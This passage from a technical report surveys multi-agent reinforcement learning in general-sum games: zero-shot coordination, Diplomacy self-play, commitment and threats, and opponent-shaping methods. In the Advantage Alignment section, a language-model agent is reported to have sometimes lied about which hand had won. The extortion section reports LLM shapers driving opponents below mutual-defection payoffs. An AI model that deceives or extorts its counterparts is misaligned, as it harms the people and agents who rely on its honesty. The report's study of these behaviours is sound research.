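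Hu and colleagues' remedy is other-play, which they explain with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, both get 1, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. Self-play picks one of the nine levers worth 1, but nothing distinguishes those nine, so two separately trained programs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play picks the lever worth 0.9 because it is the only one that both can find independently.

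Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the payoff when the two players use policies π¹ and π². Other-play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. For the levers, φ shuffles the nine that pay 1. A policy of always pulling one of them then averages 1/9, while the 0.9 lever still pays 0.9. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. Each agent sees its own shuffled version during training, so "blue means discard" is useless, because the partner may see red.

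Other-play has limits. In MacQueen and Wright's game, swapping a and b changes nothing, so every policy averages 0.5 under other-play, and no training method can do better without outside information. Other-play also leaves conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent it trained used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Finally, the designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe these as computationally hard to discover. They instead train a series of policies, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the policies at the same time.

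Hu and colleagues also tested two of the programs with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with both. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but no one played the same deck twice. The other-play agent did better on 15 decks and worse on 3.

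The self-play agent in that test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Good cross-play between near-identical training runs therefore does not guarantee good play with people. A bad cross-play score is more informative, since an agent that can't work with agents trained the same way is unlikely to work with an unfamiliar partner.

### Playing with people in Overcooked

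Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why mispredicting a partner does more damage than mispredicting an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program plans for its opponent's best reply, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the program expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7. When both players receive the same payoff, the program plans for a helpful reply from its partner, so the partner's mistakes hurt it. In the matching example, it expects 8 and gets 1.

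Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns both players 20 points. The game has five kitchens, some so narrow that the cooks block each other. They compared three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained with a small population of other agents, and one trained with a simple model of human play, made from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

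Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

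The self-play agents' habits may explain the lost points. In one kitchen, the agent used only the upper of two pots and stood waiting for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the lower one. In another, it expected both players to go round a ring in a set direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which may be why the differences were smaller with people than with a simulated human that could not adapt.

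The population agent did no better than the self-play agent, perhaps because its population contained only three agents, which had all trained together. Later work deliberately varies the partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent on several incompatible conventions, and in the ring-shaped kitchen people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The ordinary self-play convention worked well in about half of the situations where conventions mattered, but the agent also needed the others. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, and a method that varies the kitchens as well as the partners did better than earlier methods. Some of the benefit of a human model may therefore come simply from variety, an explanation that Carroll and colleagues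 had considered and thought unlikely.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, applies cross-play to a much wider range of games (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). Designers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The tests then keep the same game but change who plays it. In some tests, a few agents that the trained ones have never met join them. In others, the trained agents are the minority and have to fit in with unfamiliar agents. A third type fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves the way it does.

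The first version had 21 games and about 85 tests. In versions of the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt (where cooperating brings a high reward but is risky if the partner doesn't cooperate), some agents were trained for the group's total reward instead of their own. They did as well as the selfish agents in training but came closer to random play in the tests, because they had met only cooperators and had not learned to protect themselves from anyone else. In a game about running two chemical cycles, one method trained good teams but did badly when copies of a single agent filled every place, because its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

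*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests. In several groups of games, including one based on Overcooked, all the trained agents scored close to random play. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random beat them all because it stayed out of the competent strangers' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Not all of these failures concern conventions. The groups with near-random scores also include a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors, and in the first version of the cooking games the agents had not learned to cook with each other. Agapiou and colleagues used standard learning methods without careful tuning, so their scores show how hard the tests were for ordinary methods in 2022, but not how well a better method could do. The relevant evidence here comes from the agents that did well in training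 and badly in the tests.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can hold its place, move, carry another unit across water, or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. Units are equally strong, so attacks usually need support. An order to support a move has no effect unless it matches that move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other.

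If the surviving players agree to a draw, each one's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 14, 10 and 10 centres would score 49%, 25% and 25%. The total is always 100%, so the game is constant-sum, but two players can both gain by attacking a third.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so one network proposes a few candidates for each player. A value network scores the positions these candidates lead to, and a no-regret algorithm uses the scores to approximate an equilibrium of the one-turn game between them. DORA also tries changing the orders of neighbouring units and adds any improvements to the candidates. It then trains both networks towards the equilibrium. The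 method is a version of Nash-Q for very large games, and its exact form provably converges in two-player zero-sum games.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, scoring 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still easy to exploit, since an adversary trained against it won 90.5% of games. These two-player results resemble those in Go.

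The seven-player results are different. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against two programs that had learned from human games: DipNet, which imitates human players, and SearchBot, which adds search to imitation. In each test, one copy of one program played against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the lone player would average one seventh of the total score, or 14.3%.

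| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Some of DORA's skill carries over to games against the imitators, where it gets more than an equal share. But SearchBot gets more than twice as much against them, and DORA gets less than an equal share against SearchBot. Yet DORA is not simply weaker than SearchBot, since SearchBot gets only 1.1% when it plays against six DORAs.

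The last two rows are the best evidence of incompatible conventions. The two runs used the same method with different random seeds. If one had produced a stronger player, that player should have scored above 14.3% when alone, but both scored far below. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs reached different equilibria. For instance, two allies may need to settle who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works if both expect it, but a newcomer who expects the other arrangement gets nothing.

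*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) likewise describes DORA as playing poorly with agents other than itself in the full game. The paper's own agents use human games to stay close to how people play.

### Why self-play worked in six-player poker

Self-play can work with more than two players. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus outperformed professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, using a strategy developed through self-play without human games. It did so without the theoretical guarantee that self-play can have in two-player zero-sum games. This result is evidence against the claim that self-play needs such a game.

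MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation. Some multiplayer games are really collections of two-player games, in which each player uses one policy against everybody and adds up the results:

u_i(s) = Σ_{j ≠ i} u_ij(s_i, s_j)

A polymatrix game is made up of two-player games between pairs of players, where each player uses the same strategy in all of its games and adds up the payoffs. If the payoffs in each pairwise game have a constant total, players in a coarse correlated equilibrium can drop the shared signal and choose actions independently, with the same probabilities as before, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. No-regret self-play leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, so in these games it also leads to a Nash equilibrium, as it does in two-player constant-sum games.

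An equilibrium strategy can still leave a player vulnerable to opponents it did not train against. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. Suppose a successful attack wins 1 from its victim. If player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other, their attacks cancel out and everyone gets 0. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to attacking player 0 would win 1 from player 0 but lose 1 to the other attacker. But if both switch, player 0 loses 2.

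The policies also have to be close to an equilibrium in every pairwise game. MacQueen and Wright use two numbers to measure how far a real game is from this ideal. The first, δ, is the largest error in any player's payoff when a collection of constant-sum pairwise games stands in for the real one. The second, γ, is the most that any player could gain in a single pairwise game by changing policy. With n players, vulnerability is then at most

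(n − 1)γ + 2δ

The first term covers the n − 1 other players. Each can hurt the player only in their own pairwise game, and by at most γ, because one side's loss in that game is the other's gain. The second term appears because vulnerability is the difference between two payoffs, each of which can be off by up to δ.

The game needs to be a sum of pairwise games only in the situations that sensible players reach. In a small poker-like game that MacQueen and Wright call Bad Card, one player holds a bad card and the other two hold good ones. A bluff with the bad card wins only if both of the others fold, so the effect of one player's fold depends on whether the other folds, and no sum of pairwise games can represent that. But folding a good card is a mistake, and without that move the game splits exactly into pairwise games.

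They then measured both numbers in three-player Leduc poker, using policies from many separate self-play runs. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 on the policies' vulnerability to one another. The bounds were on average about 2.5 times the actual vulnerability. In a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play policies are highly vulnerable, δ and γ were both much larger.

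Full Texas hold'em is too big for this measurement, so the explanation of Pluribus remains a conjecture. It also depends on how good players behave, and the Leduc figures only cover opponents that learned in the same way. Someone who plays very differently could take the game outside the region where the approximation holds. Still, the explanation gives a plausible reason why results differed between poker and Diplomacy. When one Diplomacy player supports another's attack, the victim's loss depends on the combination of both players' orders. Like the effect of the two folds in Bad Card, this loss can't be split into interactions between pairs of players, but in Diplomacy such support is a normal part of good play.

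### Choosing a target for the program

If no policy is safe against everyone, a designer needs another standard. *Towards Principled Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Symmetric Games* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a program should get at least an equal share. In a symmetric game with four players and one winner, for example, a good program should win at least a quarter of the time.

Self-play can fail to earn even an equal share. In one of their examples, three players each choose 0 or 1. If they split, the two in the majority get 1 each and the other player gets −2. If all three agree, everyone gets 0, the equal share. Suppose the other two players always choose 0 in one town and always choose 1 in another. Training only with itself gives a program no information about which town it will visit. If it chooses 0 with probability q, it averages −2(1 − q) in the first town and −2q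 in the second, so in at least one of them it loses an average of 1 or more per round.

Knowing the opponents' policies is not always enough either. In the game with reversed payoffs, the odd one out gets 2 and the other two get −1. If one opponent always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, the program matches one of them whatever it does and gets −1. Ge and colleagues conclude that a program can be sure of an equal share only if its opponents all use the same policy and it adapts to that policy. If the program copied that policy, every player would have the same expected payoff, which must be 0 because the payoffs sum to 0. A best response does at least as well as copying, so it gets at least an equal share on average.

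By this standard, DORA clearly fell short against SearchBot. It scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, and because those opponents were identical, a best response would have scored at least 14.3%.

Ge and colleagues argue that treating human opponents as identical is roughly right on a large gaming site, even though individual players differ. Each opponent is drawn at random from the same crowd, so from the program's side they all follow the crowd's average policy. A no-regret algorithm can learn to respond to that policy if the policy changes slowly enough. In experiments on small games, this approach consistently earned more than an equal share against fixed human-like policies, while training methods modelled on well-known mahjong, poker and Diplomacy programs kept losing in some cases.

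Brown, who worked on both Pluribus and DORA, reached a similar view. According to the notes published as *Lecture 06* (2025), he argued in an October 2025 lecture that people's intuitions about self-play come too much from Go and chess, and that many of self-play's useful properties disappear outside two-player zero-sum games. He said that language models, like AlphaGo, had learned from human data and could use a lot of computation before answering, but still lacked AlphaGo's last step, improvement through self-play.

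Brown also questioned whether a minimax equilibrium, which is what "solving" a game usually means in game research, is the right target. A designer may instead want the policy that does best against the population of players the program will meet. In MacQueen and Wright's coordination game, suppose 70% of people play a. The best response to that population is a, which averages 0.7. Self-play chooses between a and b by chance and averages 0.5. Pluribus shows that the two targets can be close enough in practice, but a designer can't tell from self-play scores whether they are.

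### Language models

Self-play can improve language models when the training games are zero-sum. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and learned from the result.

Training one network on opposite goals was unstable at first. The model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and its scores on other tasks fell. Liu and colleagues fixed this by keeping a separate running average of the results for each role in each game and rewarding the model only for doing better than that average. For example, if the first player usually averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1.

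Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, none of which appeared in training. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%. The gains from self-play were smaller for models that had already had more training, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score rose from 23.9% to 25.9%.

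Self-play also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play the opponent improved too, and the model's win rate against its own recent versions stayed just above 50%.

These results are good evidence that competitive games can teach useful reasoning, but they don't test the problem that DORA ran into. The reasoning tests have only one player, so a model could pick up odd habits in its games without scoring lower on the tests. Even in the negotiation game, the two sides' rewards add up to zero, so no deal can benefit both. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work.

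Some other training methods called self-play are not zero-sum. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe systems in which a single model sets problems, solves them and checks the answers. They regard this as closer to an automatic curriculum than to real self-play, with no equilibrium for training to aim at. In some of these systems, the problem-setter's goal is for the solver to succeed about half the time. Both roles then do better at a 50% success rate than at 10%, so their interests partly agree. A mistake could also survive training, because a wrong answer that the model accepts as both solver and checker earns the full reward.

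Language models have one advantage over DORA because they start from human text and so already know many human conventions, but further self-play could erode that knowledge. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a 2019 attempt to improve a Diplomacy agent by self-play, which made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. A similar test for language models would be to train two copies separately on a negotiation game in which both sides can gain, then have them negotiate with each other and with people. If they scored much lower than they had in self-play, they would probably have learned private conventions.

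## Commitment, threats and opponents that learn

An opponent who has watched a program play can predict its policy and adapt to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this does not hurt a program that plays an equilibrium policy. By the minimax theorem, when players can randomise, announcing a policy first does not lower the expected score a player can guarantee.

In a general-sum game, fixing a policy first can help or hurt. The standard example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve:

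| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one player swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each player swerves half the time. Against an opponent who swerves half the time, swerving averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going straight averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so each player averages 2.

Suppose player 1 commits to going straight by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Player 2 now gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so player 2 swerves and player 1 gets 4. But if both players throw away their steering wheels, both get 0.

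Announcing the wrong policy can also hurt. If player 1 commits to swerving half the time, player 2 gets 2 from either action and may decide to go straight every time, which leaves player 1 with 0.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, an indifferent opponent's choice can't change player 1's payoff. Here player 1 can avoid the loss by going straight 51% of the time. Player 2 then gets 1.98 from swerving and 1.96 from going straight, so player 2 swerves and player 1 averages 3.51.

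### The leader's payoff

The Stackelberg payoff, or leader's payoff, is the most a player can get by committing to a policy that the other player sees and best responds to:

max over x of u₁(x, y*(x))

Here x is the leader's policy and y*(x) is the follower's best response to it. In chicken the leader's payoff is 4.

For two-player games in which the leader can randomise, von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, compared the leader's payoff with what the same player gets when both choose simultaneously. Typically the leader has a single possible payoff, which is at least as high as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the leader's payoff depends on how the follower chooses between equally good responses, the possible payoffs form an interval, which they compared with the set of equilibrium payoffs.

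This is because the leader can always announce its part of a Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is still a best response, and the leader can usually break any tie in its own favour with a small change like the 51% above.

Sometimes the leader can do better than in every equilibrium. This game comes from Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
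| **B** | 2, 5 | 4, 2 |

In the game's only equilibrium, the players randomize, and player 1 averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 2.6. If player 2 instead commits to choosing A slightly less than 75% of the time, player 1's best response is to choose B every time. Player 2 then averages almost 4.25, and player 1 still averages about 2.5.

This advantage depends on the follower seeing the commitment, believing it and responding sensibly. It also depends on there being only two players. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) reports that most of the conclusions fail with three or more players.

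### Why a tree search can't make threats

Suppose the players in chicken move in turn, and player 2 sees player 1's choice. A max^n search, which gives each player its own payoff, works backward. If player 1 goes straight, player 2 swerves to get 1 instead of 0. If player 1 swerves, player 2 goes straight. Player 1 therefore goes straight and gets 4.

Player 2 could do better by threatening to go straight whatever happens. If player 1 believed the threat, player 1 would swerve and player 2 would get 4. Player 2 could also do better by threatening to copy player 1's move. Player 1 would then get 3 for swerving and 0 for going straight, so both would swerve.

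But if player 1 goes straight anyway, carrying out either threat loses player 2 a point. A search from that position selects swerving. It picks the best move in each position as it arises, so it can't keep a commitment when doing so would lower its score, and an opponent who knows this can ignore the threat. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, a program loses nothing by playing this way, because playing the best move in every position secures the minimax value.

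AlphaZero-style search also doesn't account for how the program's own policy will change what other players learn or expect in later games. It only finds a good reply within the tree, and the training loss has no term for this effect either. Suppose a program plays chicken repeatedly against someone who swerves 40% of the time. Swerving averages 1.8 and going straight averages 1.6, so the best response is to swerve. Going straight for a while would earn 0.2 less per round, but it might teach the opponent to swerve, after which going straight would earn 4 every round.

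### Learning that anticipates learning

Opponent shaping means trying to influence what other players learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA, to correct the usual assumption that other players are a static part of the environment.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes its own parameters in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, as if the other player's policy were fixed. LOLA assumes that player 2 is about to take such a step, of size η, and chooses θ₁ to do well after it. The update is

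θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is player 1's step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The term δ ∇₁V₁ is ordinary learning. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how player 1's payoff depends on player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns.

In one-shot chicken, let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go straight. Then V₁ = 3 + a − 2b − 2ab, and V₂ is the same with a and b swapped. LOLA changes a by

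δ [(1 − 2b) + 4η(1 + a)]

At the random equilibrium, where a and b are both 0.5, the first part is zero, so a naive learner doesn't change its strategy. The second part is 6η, so LOLA moves towards going straight. A naive opponent responds by learning to swerve, and LOLA ends up with 4 and the opponent with 1.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same idea can produce cooperation. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the other got −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

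| Pair of learners | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99, −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28, −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04, −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14, −1.17 |

Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, but this assumption did not help. In a separate set of 50 runs, LOLA learners ended up playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so the other player does best by cooperating.

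LOLA needs the other player's parameters or an estimate of them from observed moves, and it is less reliable with an estimate. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour. Pairs of LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

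### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's second derivatives also make it too expensive for large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced them with quantities that many learning programs already estimate. The advantage Aᵢ,ₜ is how much better the actions at step t are for player i than the average from that state. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes player 1's action more likely if A₁,ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

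A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁,ₖ) A₂,ₜ

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the game has gone well for player 1 so far, the term favours actions that help player 2. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt player 2.

For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +2 for player 2. If player 1's only earlier advantage was +1, in the previous round, then A* is −0.5 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.12, and cooperation becomes more likely. If that earlier advantage was −1, A* is −2.12 and cooperation becomes less likely. This resembles tit-for-tat, which is roughly what the trained agents played in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

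Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero when the policies already form a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore doesn't disturb a good equilibrium, but it also can't move two players away from constant defection once they have settled on it.

Advantage Alignment was also tested in a Melting Pot game in which seven agents share apple bushes that stop regrowing if the agents pick them bare. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the test's other players scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next-best method scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

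*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. In one game, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then submit their claims simultaneously. They earn the most together if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

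| Training of player | Training of opponent | Player's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total reward | Total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training for the total reward produced agents that cooperated with each other but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment got most of the gains from cooperation and lost little to greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained new ones to beat them, the new ones learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, sometimes lied about which hand had won.

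The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs became greedy, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Lee, Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original prisoner's dilemma result with small networks in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), but all six runs failed. Nobody had released the code for that experiment, so they had to rebuild the method, and their version may be at fault.

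### Shaping as extortion

A method that can teach an opponent to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has extortion strategies. With the report's usual payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection), one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
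|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the other player defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against the extortioner, an opponent who always defects gets 1 per round, while one who always cooperates gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. The opponent therefore does better by giving in than by resisting, even though the extortioner takes most of the gain. Levi and colleagues identify extortion as the Stackelberg strategy of this game, so we should expect a learner that gets better at leading to find it.

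The newer methods do exploit naive learners. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, trains a small network to act as a learning rule. After every 20 rounds, the network uses the agent's own experience to adjust the agent's policy, without access to the opponent's parameters or payoffs. With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round against a naive learner, which got 0.90, less than mutual defection would have given it. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. When DUOS played its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on changing the policy gradually. Against copies of itself, DUOS cooperated 93% of the time.

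Language models can learn to do this too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a model trained as a shaper held its opponent to a payoff of 0.1 per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, again less than each player gets when both defect.

### When two shapers meet

If two players both use the extortion strategy above, they eventually defect in the same round. Neither ever cooperates again, and both get 1 from then on.

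LOLA does worse in chicken, where its update always points towards going straight if η is more than 1/4, whatever the other player does. Two such learners both end up with 0. Each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner that will give way, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour.

Lee and colleagues tested several shapers in repeated chicken with the payoffs used here. M-FOS and SHAPER are older methods that learn through many rounds of trial and error how to steer an opponent. The table gives the average payoff per round for the player in each row.

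| Player | Against a naive learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS | 3.91 | – | 0.06 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.26 | – |
| DUOS | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the chicken tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER each got almost the full leader's payoff from a naive learner and almost nothing from each other. The naive learner did better against them than DUOS did, because the naive learner gave way. The naive learner came second of seven overall, and M-FOS came last. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. DUOS had trained partly against copies of itself, and two copies averaged 2.92 each in chicken, even though they had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma.

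### Welfare equilibria

Levi and colleagues argue that these crashes are a predictable result of the shapers' aim. They show that LOLA and several related methods approximate Stackelberg strategies, so in chicken each shaper tries to lead. Their remedy is to keep the assumption that the other player will best respond, but to change what the leader maximises:

max over x of w(x, y*(x))

Here w is a welfare function. If w is the player's own payoff, the result is the ordinary Stackelberg strategy. An egalitarian player maximises the lower of the two payoffs, and a player who cares about fairness minimises the difference between them. When both players choose policies this way, the result is a welfare equilibrium.

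In chicken, an egalitarian leader goes straight just over half the time. If the other player swerves, which is the best response, the leader gets about 3.5 and the other player about 2. The table shows the payoffs when both players lead, rounded to the nearest half point.

| | Maximise own payoff | Maximise the lower payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximise own payoff** | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| **Maximise the lower payoff** | 0.5, 2 | 2, 2 |

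A selfish player therefore has a reason to adopt the egalitarian aim against another leader, since that aim never does worse and avoids the crash. Against a follower, the selfish aim is better, because the player earns 4 instead of 3.5.

No single welfare function works in every game. In the battle of the sexes, both meeting places give the worse-off player 1, so two egalitarian players can aim for different places and get nothing. Minimising the difference between their payoffs leads them to the equilibrium in which both randomise, and each gets 2/3 on average. In another of Levi and colleagues' games, minimising the difference gives both players 0, while the egalitarian aim gives them 2 and 3.

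Their algorithm, WelFuSe, learns which welfare function to use. It runs a shaping method such as LOLA with different welfare functions over several episodes, and favours those that have earned the player the highest payoff. In chicken, WelFuSe learned to maximise its own payoff against a naive learner and did as well as the LOLA variant it was built on. Against a copy of itself, it stopped maximising its own payoff and avoided the crash.

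WelFuSe learns this by trying the selfish aim and sometimes crashing, and both players start again with new policies after each episode. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a program that meets a stranger only once cannot learn this way. The egalitarian and fairness functions compare the two players' payoffs directly, so doubling one player's payoffs can change the recommended policy even though neither player's best responses change. Levi and colleagues propose a rescaled version that avoids this problem, but it requires first working out both players' Stackelberg strategies.

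## Adding a model of the actual players to the search

No policy is safe with every possible player in a general-sum game, but a program rarely has to play with all of them. If a designer can predict how the actual players will behave, the program can still search before each move, as AlphaZero does, but take the other players' moves from those predictions instead of assuming that the other players want it to lose.

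### Monte Carlo tree search with predicted moves

The simplest version treats the other players as part of the environment, as MuZero does with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. The search branches only on the program's own moves and uses a fixed model to supply everyone else's. It passes values back up the tree without flipping their sign.

*Know your Enemy* (Weil, Czech and colleagues, 2023) adds a model of the opponents to the search in Pommerman, a game in which four players move simultaneously on a grid and try to blow each other up. Each player has six possible actions, so a full search of ten steps, about long enough to see a new bomb explode, would cover roughly 10³¹ positions. If a model supplies the three opponents' moves, the same search covers about 60 million. The paper also tests a compromise that searches the nearest opponent's moves as well as the player's own, taking that opponent's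 value to be the negative of the player's, and uses the model for the other two.

They trained a network to imitate SimpleCpp, a hand-written program, and also used SimpleCpp as the model of the opponents. The table shows how often the resulting agents won against three copies of SimpleCpp, and against three copies of SimplePy, a similar program from the official version of the game. An equal share of wins among the four players would be 25%.

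| Moves in the search | Training of the agent's network | Wins against SimpleCpp | Wins against SimplePy | Ties against SimplePy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Imitation | 78% | 78% | 12% |
| Own and nearest opponent's | Imitation | 91% | 66% | 32% |
| Own | Imitation, then games against SimpleCpp | 94% | 65% | 30% |

With an accurate model, every agent won more than three-quarters of its games. When the opponents changed to SimplePy, the two best agents lost much of their advantage, mostly by tying games instead of winning them. Weil and colleagues suspect that the search over the nearest opponent's moves overestimated how well SimplePy would play and became too defensive. The agent that trained against SimpleCpp had learned to stand still and wait for its opponents to blow themselves up. This works against SimpleCpp, but Weil and colleagues expect it to fail against better players. The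 remaining agent did equally well against both programs, so a slightly wrong model does not always make an agent play worse.

### Working out who the others are

Like prob-max^n, a program can keep a list of possible player types and update its beliefs about them as it watches the others play. After each move, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have made that move, and then rescaling the beliefs to add up to 1. Suppose a robot is heading for one of two doors and steps towards its target 90% of the time. If the program starts with equal beliefs, one step to the left raises its belief in the left-hand door to 90%, and a second step left raises it to about 99%.

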